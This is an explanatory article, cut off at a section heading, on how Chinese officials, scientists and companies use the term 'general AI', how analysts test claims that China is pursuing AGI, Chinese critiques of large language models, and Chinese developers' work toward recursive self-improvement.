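# China's claims to be moving toward artificial general intelligence, and how outside analysts test them

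## What "general AI" means in Chinese, and what kinds of claim are made

General AI is the most literal English translation of 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), the term that Chinese officials, scientists and company founders use for artificial intelligence that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. Some of them mean a machine that matches a person at most mental work, which English speakers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others mean something much closer to existing chatbots. Foreign governments, especially the American one, want to know whether China is trying to build human-level AI and how far it has got. Much of the evidence consists of public statements in Chinese, so any conclusion depends heavily on what the speakers meant.

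In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) points out that the plan used the term "general AI" only once, in passing. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, told officials to attach importance to developing general AI. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a 2023 post by Heide for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that no earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted it. Company founders state the goal more directly. Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English letters.

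Analysts read this record in opposite ways. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) calls AGI a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners. In April, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI is not the policymakers' goal. They disagree partly over what the Chinese term for "general AI" means.

### One term, three translations

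The Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, combines three ordinary words. 通用 means "for general use", from 通, "going through" or "reaching everywhere", and 用, "use"; the same word describes a universal charger. 人工 joins "person" and "work" to mean man-made, and 智能 joins "wisdom" and "ability" to mean intelligence. The opposite of 通用 is 专用, "for special use". English-speaking researchers use "narrow AI" for systems of this kind, such as a program that only plays Go. Yan, in *论通用人工智能之"通"* (on the "general" in general AI), points out that 通 can mean either that a system is not limited to a single domain or that it resembles human intelligence. A system could easily work across domains without resembling human intelligence.

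Heide lists three English translations of the Chinese term, used depending on context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". They differ in meaning. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* defines AGI by a general ability to learn and reason at the human level or beyond. "General-purpose" sets a much lower standard. The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* applies it to the models behind ChatGPT simply because they can do more than one task, unlike earlier systems. "General AI" could mean either. Heide also cites a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which could also fit both.

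The English terms are almost as ambiguous. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines "general AI" and "AGI" in a single entry, which requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks. The entry includes a note that people often use "AGI" in a stronger sense, for systems that can do everything a human can.

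The choice of translation can change what a Chinese policy appears to claim. In the Beijing city government's 2023 measures to promote general AI, one heading reads 系统构建大模型等通用人工智能技术体系 (roughly, "systematically build large models and other general AI technology systems"). These large models are mainly large language models, neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. The character 等, "and the like", marks large models as one example of 通用人工智能 technology. If that term is translated as "general-purpose AI", the city is making an ordinary industrial policy promise to support chatbot technology and its relatives, but if it is translated as "AGI", the city seems to be classing the models of 2023 as part of the technology of human-level AI.

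The Beijing Municipal Government's (2023) own English version uses "AGI" and changes the grammar: "Create Large Models and Technological Systems for Orderly AGI Development". This wording presents large models as a step toward AGI, whereas the Chinese presents them as an example of general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stays closer to the Chinese with "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems".

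The context doesn't settle which sense is meant. Elsewhere in the measures, the city wants "AGI technologies" used in government services, medicine and finance. The term must have the weaker sense there, because a technology that doesn't exist yet can't be installed. But the city also calls for new paths to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI, and there the term seems to mean a distant research goal.

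Embodied AI (具身) learns by acting in an environment through a real or simulated body. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai, describes it as a closed loop in which a model is given hands and feet, acts, and learns again from the results. Brain-inspired AI (类脑) draws on the structure or workings of the brain, sometimes only loosely. In the Chinese programs that Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *China's Advanced AI Research*, the label covered both mathematical models of real brain processes and work called brain-inspired only because intelligence first arose in brains.

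### Attempts to pin the word down

In that 2022 study, the CSET team tried to avoid the problem by dropping the term "AGI". They objected that people define AGI, and test for it, by comparison with humans, which brings consciousness, emotion and morality into a question that should be about solving problems. An analyst looking for an artificial human may miss a broadly capable system that doesn't resemble one, and may ignore research in a country that cares less about the resemblance. The team thought China was such a country.

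They also pointed to the Chinese word order. "General" modifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so the term need not imply a human-style "general intelligence". Chinese writers can also say 人工通用智能, which copies the English order, but few do. In the hundreds of Chinese documents the team examined, the term was consistent with a search for more broadly capable AI, which might end up below, at or above human level.

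The team's 2022 definition treats "general AI" as a synonym for "advanced AI" and includes brain-computer interfaces. Such a broad definition makes Chinese work on general AI easy to find, but the reader learns less from finding it. CSET has also not used the definition consistently. In 2025 Hannas and colleagues defined general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, which is what most people mean by AGI. Hannas and Chang also told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably. They said the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI.

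Chinese scientific papers differ in which phrase they equate with AGI. *从基础智能到通用智能* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey in a Chinese journal, puts "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" in brackets right after 通用人工智能. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on safety risks, uses AGI for 强人工智能, "strong AI". The second paper's co-authors include Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two of the best-placed AI scientists in China.

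Chan reaches the opposite view based on government texts. Chan argues that when the term appears in Chinese policy documents at all, it means something like general-purpose AI, and that "AI" and "general AI" seem almost interchangeable in the Beijing measures. Chan's evidence includes an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that explained the Politburo's phrase by contrasting general AI with specialized AI.

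The newspaper passage that Chan quotes doesn't fit this argument well, though. It says general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalize the way a person does. But its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech together and draws on relevant experience when it meets a new task. A good multimodal chatbot might meet this official description. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* (on the many faces of general AI), Liu complains that technical writers have no consistent definition or measure of general AI and that promoters oversell it, which seems fair on this evidence.

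The best translation depends on the speaker. "AGI" suits Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who said in a 2025 speech that he meant a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. "General AI" is safer for a speaker who hasn't said whether they mean human-level ability, because it doesn't commit them to that meaning.

### Who is speaking

A statement also weighs more or less depending on who makes it. These are the main speakers:

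- The State Council sets national plans, which ministries and local governments then carry out.
- The ministries and national regulators fund research and write detailed rules. Several of them jointly issued the country's 2023 regulation on generative AI.
- City governments support companies and laboratories with money, data and computing power. Beijing's matters most, since many of the leading firms and institutes are there.
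- The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the national research academy. Its Institute of Automation (CASIA) works on large models and on brain-inspired AI.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a state-backed institute with a reputation for large models. Huang Tiejun founded it.
- The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a separate body, which Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, set up in 2020. The city and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed it, according to Johnson.
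- The companies range from giants such as Alibaba and Tencent to younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Their founders have investors and recruits to impress.

### Four claims that people run together

Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Pengcheng Lab, once said that AI was at a critical stage on the way to "strong artificial intelligence", and that by 2030 China's AI would reach the world's leading level. Hannas and colleagues quote the two remarks together. Gao did not say that China expects to reach strong AI first, by 2030, though a hurried reader could take the remarks that way. Aiming at general AI, working on it, making progress toward it and reaching it first are four different claims, and each needs different evidence.

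A claim about aims is the easiest kind to make. If a person or laboratory states a goal clearly and repeats it for years to different audiences, that is close to proof that they hold it. Zhu put the goal into the name of an institute. Many people speak for a state, so its claim needs more evidence. The goal should appear in the plans that ministries answer to, with a definition and preferably a budget. If the leadership leaves the goal out of its written priorities, that counts against the claim. Chan observes that the AI+ initiative, the national plan of August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life, does not refer directly to AGI.

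The translation problem is most serious when analysts list scientists who support general AI. Hannas and colleagues list Zeng Yi, a CASIA scientist prominent in AI safety, as on record backing it. In the sentence they quote, Zeng says that "a certain general ability" may help a system cope with situations its designers did not foresee. That is an argument for less brittle software, which would be a stretch to read as an endorsement of human-level machines.

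A claim that someone is working on general AI is about activity, so analysts can check it against papers, grants, job notices, laboratories and purchases of computing power. The claim fails if those people publish nothing on the subject, or if their projects are ordinary applied AI under a fashionable label. The second failure is hard to detect when the definition of general AI is loose. For example, Xiamen University's artificial-brain project ended in 2011, and a 2017 survey of AGI programs worldwide dropped it. In 2021 the CSET team found no "hot" AGI program at the university, but did find a new AI institute, joint papers with large technology companies, and a professor who called one technical problem the key to AGI. The team still concluded that there was ample evidence of the university moving back toward AGI research, "if it ever left it", though it is hard to think what finding would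 have counted against that conclusion.

There is no agreed way to measure progress toward AGI. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there were "no metrics to measure progress" toward advanced AI, and Stanford HAI warns that claims about AGI are hard to verify without an accepted test. On some definitions, AGI has already been achieved. HKU's glossary entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧* cites a February 2026 news report about an article in *Nature* that argues AGI exists now.

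Outsiders can track particular abilities. A claim of progress would be supported if a system did well on tasks its makers did not choose, in tests that other people run, and if its successor did better across many kinds of task. Those results would not show how far the system still is from general AI. The claim should lose credibility if the system does well in demonstrations but fails elsewhere, or if its only good scores come from a test its developers wrote. Zhu and a colleague have published their own test, the Tong Test, which assesses a system's values along with its vision, language and movement.

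"We will be first" is a forecast about rivals' progress as well as one's own. It can't be confirmed until someone builds a general AI, and even then the parties would have to agree on what counts as one. Until then, analysts can compare how Chinese and foreign systems score on the same tests at the same date, whether the gap is shrinking, and how many chips and researchers each side has available. A large and persistent gap would make the forecast less believable without refuting it.

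Some claims to be first are about past achievements, and whether they hold can depend almost entirely on how the speaker defines the category. In a BIGAI brochure, World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), the institute credits Zhu's team with releasing in 2024 the world's first "general intelligent person" (通用智能人), a little girl called Tong Tong.

Whether China wants to reach AGI first is a separate question, and actions are a better guide to it than forecasts. Chan suggests that a government racing to AGI would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, centralize the country's computing power and keep its best models closed. As of February 2026, Chan saw Beijing doing none of these.

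### What open sources can and cannot settle

Nearly everything outsiders know about China's work on general AI comes from open sources, which are public materials such as speeches, plans, papers and job notices. (The term is unrelated to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.) Readers can check these sources themselves, and analysts can test one kind of evidence against another. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from CSET, compares stated aspirations with the published scientific record. A laboratory that has announced a program and then published on it for years deserves more belief than one that has only announced a program.

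Silence is harder to interpret, because analysts can miss work that isn't secret. In mid-2021 Hannas and colleagues ranked Chinese organizations by the number of AI papers they had published in Chinese journals. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second, with 1,249 papers in 2020, and had been first in 2015. Hannas and colleagues had followed Chinese AI for years without noticing this. They had also missed an AI computing center that opened in Wuhan that May and soon supplied the computing power for a CASIA project that the institute described as general AI.

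Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI. He also acknowledged having no view into China's defense sector, according to a LessWrong post, *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. If specialists can overlook a whole city's activity in plain view, failing to find a national AGI program is only moderate evidence that there is none, and weaker evidence still where the work would be classified.

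## Chinese scientists who look beyond large language models

Many of China's best-known AI scientists doubt that large language models can become general AI on their own. Hannas and colleagues collected their statements for CSET's 2025 brief. Some think large models are the wrong place to start. More would keep the models and add what they think is missing, such as a body or learning rules borrowed from the brain. Both groups criticize much the same faults, so a reader who looks only at the criticisms will overestimate how many want to abandon large models.

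### Small data, big tasks

Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, thinks large language models are the wrong place to start in building general intelligence. He compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. In his view, adding parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, improves a model without bringing it closer to general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues quote his list of what existing models lack, which includes a cognitive architecture, causal and mathematical reasoning, and workings that people can interpret.

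Chinese critics call the usual method "big data, small task", where the small task is predicting the next word. In Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview for a state-run news outlet, Zhu recommends a "small data, big tasks" approach instead and gives three requirements for general AI. It must handle unlimited tasks, including ones that nobody defined in advance. It must also find tasks for itself, which Zhu describes with the phrase 眼里有活儿, used of a person who sees what needs doing without being told. Finally, its own values must drive its decisions, whereas data drive the decisions of present models.

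The second and third requirements are connected. A chatbot waits for a prompt, but an agent that acts without one needs some reason to do one thing and not another. Zhu thinks values supply that reason. For example, an agent that prefers a tidy room will notice a messy table and clear it. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reproduces a March 2025 feature from *Science*, which BIGAI helped to support, where Zhu compares language models to parrots, which repeat words, and general AI to a crow, which gets what it wants in the real world.

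The same feature describes his "CUV framework", which treats an agent as a point in a mathematical space. C is the agent's cognitive architecture, or how it thinks and decides. U is a set of functions for its ability to understand and affect its surroundings, and V is a set of value functions that motivate it. As the feature presents it, the framework is mostly notation that names the parts of an agent without explaining how V would lead an agent to set itself a task when a baby cries.

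An agent that sets its own tasks also seems harder to control than one that waits for instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked Zhu a question like this at a 2023 conference. Zhu answered that developers could start with the agent in a "cage" and gradually expand the abilities and values they allow it, as regulators have done with self-driving cars on particular roads. He added that people could control an agent better if they could read its cognitive architecture. This would be an advantage of the approach if someone could build a capable agent whose architecture stays readable.

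Zhu clearly means something human-like by general AI. In Yuan's interview, he says that general AI must align with human logical thinking, and BIGAI's showpiece is a simulated child. "AGI" would therefore have been a better translation of his term than "general purpose artificial intelligence", which CSET's translator used in the interview. That translation is in line with CSET's 2022 argument that the Chinese term need not imply human-like AI.

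Zhu also makes a political argument, saying that an American "narrative" presents data, computing power and chips as barriers other countries can't overcome, which drains their confidence and draws capital to the United States. China would benefit from a route to general AI that needed little data and few chips. That gives Zhu a reason to hope he is right, but it isn't evidence for or against his view.

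### The "Brain in a Vat" argument

The fullest statement of the case against language models is a 2023 paper from BIGAI. Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Words get their meaning from a connection to things in the world.
2. A model that has learned only from text has no such connection.
3. So its fluency isn't understanding, and it will fail where patterns in its training text don't help.
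4. Tests show it failing in just those places.
5. What it lacks is action: an intelligent agent has to learn by doing things and seeing what happens.

The first two steps come from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a brain in a vat of nutrients, with a computer feeding it a convincing simulation of ordinary life. Putnam argued that such a brain could speak fluently about vats without meaning what other people mean, since it had never encountered a real one. Ma and colleagues say a language model is in the same position. They set two sessions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, talking to each other about the hot weather. Within a few exchanges the two began thanking each other repeatedly and never stopped. This is weak evidence, because two polite strangers limited to the same topic might not have a much better conversation.

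The paper's test results are more substantial, and many of them come from other researchers. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and did well in history and geography, but it did badly in subjects where cramming helps less. It scored 11 percent on fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam, against a human average of 73, and a little over 20 percent on the mathematics part of an Indian engineering entrance exam. Other researchers had announced that GPT-4 could solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ma and colleagues gave it the original problem, which was harder than the version those researchers had used. GPT-4 guessed the right function, but its proof contained steps that don't follow.

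One experiment tried to separate reasoning from familiarity with words. The experimenters replaced the nouns and adjectives in logic puzzles about bears and cows with meaningless codes, leaving the logic unchanged. GPT-4's best score on deduction fell from 91 percent to 71. On induction, where the model has to infer the rule from examples, its best score fell from 54 percent to 9. Ma and colleagues describe the results with codes as close to random. That description fits the weaker ChatGPT, which got about 56 percent on deduction when guessing would give 50, but not GPT-4's deduction score, which was about twenty points above chance.

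They also worried that the high scores might be inflated. Test questions and training text both usually come from the internet, so a model may have already seen the answers. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or memorized it.

The paper then lists four traits that general AI would need: Zhu's three requirements plus a world model, meaning an internal picture of how physical and social things behave. It argues that the range of tasks must be unlimited because any threshold would be arbitrary, since an agent that isn't generally intelligent with N tasks can't become so by learning one more. This argument fails because a boundary can be vague and still have clear cases on both sides. The same reasoning would show that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one more hair never makes the difference.

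The last step borrows from Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that people who seem to know something but don't act on it don't yet know it. Ma and colleagues use the example of a baby learning what a cup is. The baby learns by drinking from the cup, feeling its weight and perhaps dropping it. Seeing its shape isn't enough, because bowls are round too and some cups have no handle.

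Ma and colleagues also cite the "blicket" experiments on children. A machine lights up and makes a noise when someone puts a blicket on it, and the child has to find out which objects are blickets. Children who test the objects do better than children who only watch, especially on questions about what would happen if someone added or removed an object. In a simulated version, language models did no better than an agent choosing at random. Ma and colleagues think this was because the internet contains little about blickets for the models to memorize. They conclude that researchers should build a rich virtual world, which they call a "Tong-verse", where agents can learn by playing with things.

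The argument is weakest between steps four and five. GPT-4 may have failed these tests because it had no body, or because it was an early model that wasn't very good at reasoning. Nothing in the paper distinguishes between these explanations, but results from later models could help. If GPT-4 failed because it had no body, later models trained in the same general way should have kept failing.

### The Tong Test

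Zhu's group also designed a test for the kind of AI it wants. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) places the agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with objects and other agents, some of whom may be people using virtual reality equipment. The name comes from 通, the first character of the Chinese term for general AI.

The designers define a task as a pair, $T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}})$: where things start and where they should end up. Each $\phi$ is a set of world states that count as equivalent for the task:

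$$\phi = \{s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\ i = 1, \dots, k\}$$

Here $s$ is a state of the simulated world, each $f_i$ measures one feature of it, and $t_i$ is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, the initial set contains every state in which the cup is empty, and the target set every state in which it is full. States that differ only in the color of the curtains belong to the same set. Features can also be social, such as how likely another agent thinks it is that the cup is in the kitchen. A program can create tasks indefinitely by choosing new combinations of objects, features and actions.

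Testers score five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, movement, and learning. Each has five levels, which the designers based partly on milestones psychologists use for infants. An agent's level is that of the hardest tasks it can complete. Clearing a table, for instance, might require level 2 in vision and level 3 in movement.

The unusual score is the sixth, which measures values. It also has five levels, which run from bodily survival through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Hannas and colleagues list a basic and an advanced level for the agent itself, a basic and an advanced level for its relations with others, and one level for the group. To measure an agent's values, testers put it in a scene and give it no goal. If a cup is dangerously near the edge of a table and the agent moves it without being asked, that counts as valuing safety. Other scenes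 might include a crying baby, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors.

Peng and colleagues say the agent's values should be those of human society and not of a particular organization, and they want separate systems to restrain the agent in case those values fail. Hannas and colleagues are more suspicious and expect the Party to decide the values, which would give it a general AI that reinforces its ideology. That could well happen, but it is a prediction about who would control the system, since survival, emotional ties and group welfare are not especially socialist values.

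The test has several problems as a measure of general AI. Peng and colleagues admit that nobody can run infinitely many tasks, so the test has to rely on a finite sample, which is what they criticize in older tests. An agent might also move the cup because its developers trained it on many scenes with cups near edges, and its behavior would look the same as if it cared about safety. Generating new scenes each time only partly solves this. And if a system lacks one of the abilities, the platform can fill the gap with a built-in module, which then contributes to the system's score.

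The test also assumes Zhu's own idea of general AI. A system that had no body and never acted unprompted would score badly however well it did everything else. People who share Zhu's idea will think that low score is correct, but others will learn little about general AI from it.

### Scientists who would add to large models

Huang Tiejun, who founded BAAI, thinks general AI will need three routes together. Information models, which include today's language models, learn from big data with a lot of computing power. Embodied models learn by reinforcement, in which the system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Brain emulation copies the working of the brain itself. Hannas and colleagues report that Huang expects large models to keep improving with size, but he describes what they gain as "static emergence based on big data". An embodied system, by contrast, can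 acquire new abilities from its surroundings.

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded Zhipu, has even less reason to oppose large models, since he has designed several. He says the scaling law, the regular improvement that comes with more data and computing power, "still has a long way to go". But he also says human-level AI has to be "embodied in the world" and that studying the brain may help to inspire it. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, wants to combine large models with physical principles and with knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them.

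Xu Bo, the director of CASIA, and Pu Muming, who directs a brain science center at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concentrate on how networks learn. Developers train nearly all large models by backpropagation. The model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and works backward through every layer to calculate how much each connection contributed and how to adjust it. This works very well but takes enormous amounts of computation. Brains probably don't do it, because there is no obvious way for information about an error calculated elsewhere to reach a connection between two neurons.

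Xu and Pu suggest that rules from biology could improve or replace backpropagation. One candidate strengthens the connection from one neuron to another if the first fires just before the second, and weakens it if the first fires just after. This rule depends only on those two neurons, so no signal has to travel back through the whole network. Another candidate uses chemical signals like the brain's to alter how easily connections change. A third has separate rules for short-term and long-term memory, so that some changes fade and others last. Xu and Pu present these rules as a way to help large models grow into general AI.

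Zeng Yi, also at CASIA, holds views closer to Zhu's. His team "firmly believes" that truly meaningful and beneficial AI can come only from mirroring the structure of the human brain and the mechanisms of evolution. He is building a system for general AI out of spiking neurons.

An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function and passes on a number. A spiking neuron builds up a charge that leaks away over time, and it sends a pulse only when the charge reaches a threshold, after which the charge resets. In a simple version:

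$$v_t = \lambda v_{t-1} + x_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the charge at time $t$, $x_t$ is the new input and $\lambda$ is the fraction of charge that remains after each step. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and each incoming pulse adds 0.6. Two pulses in consecutive steps bring the charge to 0.48 + 0.6 = 1.08, and the neuron fires. If an empty step separates them, the charge reaches only 0.984 and the neuron doesn't fire. The timing of the pulses therefore carries information. A silent neuron also needs very little energy on hardware built for such neurons.

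The brain proves that a network of spiking neurons can be generally intelligent, but Zeng needs a separate argument to support the claim that only such a network can.

Some other critics are hard to classify. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive with a post at Peking University, supports the view that ChatGPT's technical approach won't lead to real intelligence. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, says that concentrating only on adding parameters won't lead there either. A company building large models could accept Li's claim without changing its plans.

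### How common these views were

In a survey conducted before ChatGPT for CSET's 2020 report *China AI-Brain Research*, 74 percent of respondents said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. People who work in that field have good reason to say so, and respondents who agreed could still believe that other methods would lead to AGI too.

The other survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018), asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 28 years among respondents from China and 76 among those from the United States. They answered in 2016, so these forecasts pointed to about 2044 and 2092. The difference suggests that Chinese interest in human-level AI began before ChatGPT. But the forecasts don't show which method the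 respondents expected to work, and both groups answered before language models could hold a conversation.

### The reasoning objection after the Riemann proof

The critics' most testable claim was that language models can't really reason. Hannas and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the models have no explicit mechanism for reasoning and that no theory supports the hope that reasoning will "emerge" from predicting the next word. They thought chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, likely explained the better results of OpenAI's o1 model. But in their view such techniques still lacked a core "reasoning engine".

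The brief uses the lack of a reasoning engine to argue that language models are far from general AI and that China might gain by pursuing other routes. That argument works only if the lack limits what the models can do. The point could also be read as a claim about design, that nobody has built a separate reasoning part into these models. That may still be true, but not much follows from it.

In mathematics it hasn't. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts the results that followed: a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, hundreds of further results in October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all nontrivial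 zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out.

The system behind the proof was Claude, which Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, describes as a large language model. It worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's contributions was to say how long a chain of theta lifts the argument needed. (Theta lifts are operations that carry one kind of highly symmetric function to another.)

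Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it without errors. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

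This refutes the idea that good results in mathematics come from memorization, since no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to memorize. It is also a large change from 2023, when GPT-4 gave an olympiad answer that Lean would have rejected at the first invalid step.

A defender of the brief could say that Alpöge did the reasoning. By his own account his guidance mattered, and he and Claude had worked together for months. But many of the other results needed much less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. (That report counts 377 results, and Williams counts 706.)

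The defender could also say that Lean was the reasoning engine. This argument is more interesting because a language model with a proof checker is a kind of hybrid, which some critics had asked for. But a checker only accepts or rejects steps, so something else had to come up with them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human experts have also worked through an AI proof of that hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

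Zhu's position holds up a little better than the brief's. He said that enlarging existing models would not produce general AI, and the models of 2026 differ from GPT-4 in training as well as size, so their success doesn't show that size alone was enough. But he also said that language models can't lead to general AI partly because they lack mathematical reasoning, and that reason no longer holds. The explanation in "Brain in a Vat" is also weaker now, because Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without a childhood spent handling objects such as cups.

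Lacking a body should matter least in mathematics, where definitions fix what the terms mean and a system can get a long way by relating symbols to other symbols. A computer can also say for certain whether a mathematical answer is right. The brief's complaint about hallucination, the confident production of false statements, therefore has much less force when the proof checker Lean is checking the work than it does elsewhere. Williams raises the possibility that the ability doesn't carry far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

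BIGAI's own tests give some support to the objection about physical skill. *TongSIM*, a December 2025 paper on the institute's simulated world, reports that agents running on multimodal language models (which take in images as well as text) did well on some tasks but were poor at long-range planning, complex spatial reasoning and following social norms. *General Testing*, the current version of BIGAI's Tong Test, now compares agents with children aged three to four and five to six. On one set of household tasks, the best listed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 24.53. On another set, the gap between models and people is much smaller, with OpenAI's o3 at 67.70 and people at 74.74. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did worse than o3 on both sets, which suggests that progress in other areas doesn't automatically carry over to housework. But all these models date from 2025, and the critics' experience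 with mathematics is a good reason not to treat their scores as a limit.

Zhu's demand that an agent find its own tasks also remains mostly unmet, since people chose the problems. There are small exceptions. Earlier in 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different new result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. That looks a bit like finding its own task, though within a job that a person had assigned.

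The proof has even less to do with learning from small data, and it doesn't address continual learning, which Xu and Pu's memory rules might help with. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use new information in its prompt, but keeping it permanently takes more training, which can damage what the model learned earlier. A mathematician who spent six weeks proving the Riemann hypothesis would become a better mathematician, but a model with fixed parameters wouldn't improve unless its developers then trained it on the work.

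## Chinese developers who expect general AI from large models

A model with fixed parameters can still contribute to progress by helping its developers build its successor. Several Chinese companies say they are now trying this. Like American companies, they call it recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning that AI improves the process of making AI, so each gain speeds the next. Founders and scientists at companies that sell large models talk about it most. They share Zhu's interest in general AI, but they expect to reach it by building on their existing models.

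### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. ChinaTalk reports that the company made internal bets on three paths to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality. All three extend large models, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots.

Some of DeepSeek's newer work is on sandboxes, isolated computer environments where agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) can practice running code without damaging anything outside. In September 2026 DeepSeek and Tsinghua University presented DSec, which can produce about three million sandboxes a day, according to *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, a survey of Chinese work on RSI by the technology news site 雷峰网. In the site's view, Liang's projects all serve one plan, to reduce the computing power that AGI and RSI require. That may be right, but sandboxes that need little computing power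 would also help a company with no interest in AGI train a better coding assistant.

Eddie Wu of Alibaba goes further than Liang. In September 2025 he called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, as the goal. In ChinaTalk's summary of how he thinks this would happen, a model that learns only from a fixed body of data will hit a limit, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. As AI enters more physical settings, Wu expects it to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data pipelines and upgrade its own architecture.

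Wu commits himself to very little by calling AGI a certainty unless he gives a date. His point about data is more substantial, but it doesn't show that AI needs the physical world. Models already go beyond what people have written down by also learning through trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers.

Yang Zhilin's company, Moonshot, has put a lot of computing power into this kind of learning. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and 雷峰网 reports that training and testing it took more than 51 million sandboxes. People give the model a sandbox and a final goal, and it works through dozens of steps. When something fails, it reads the logs, finds the faulty code and tries again. Engineers used to get up at night to deal with unstable training. Now a separate agent monitors the training run,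 and if it becomes unstable, the agent picks the best match from 26 existing recovery plans and rolls the run back. This automation is useful, but choosing among known remedies falls far short of designing a new model.

Others have made broader predictions. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, said that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that she already saw "an implementable and actionable path" to it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) notes that policymakers and investors packed the room. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called RSI "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In the same post, jacquesthibs reports the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, though Wu is an obvious exception.

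### Tang Jie and the smallest loop

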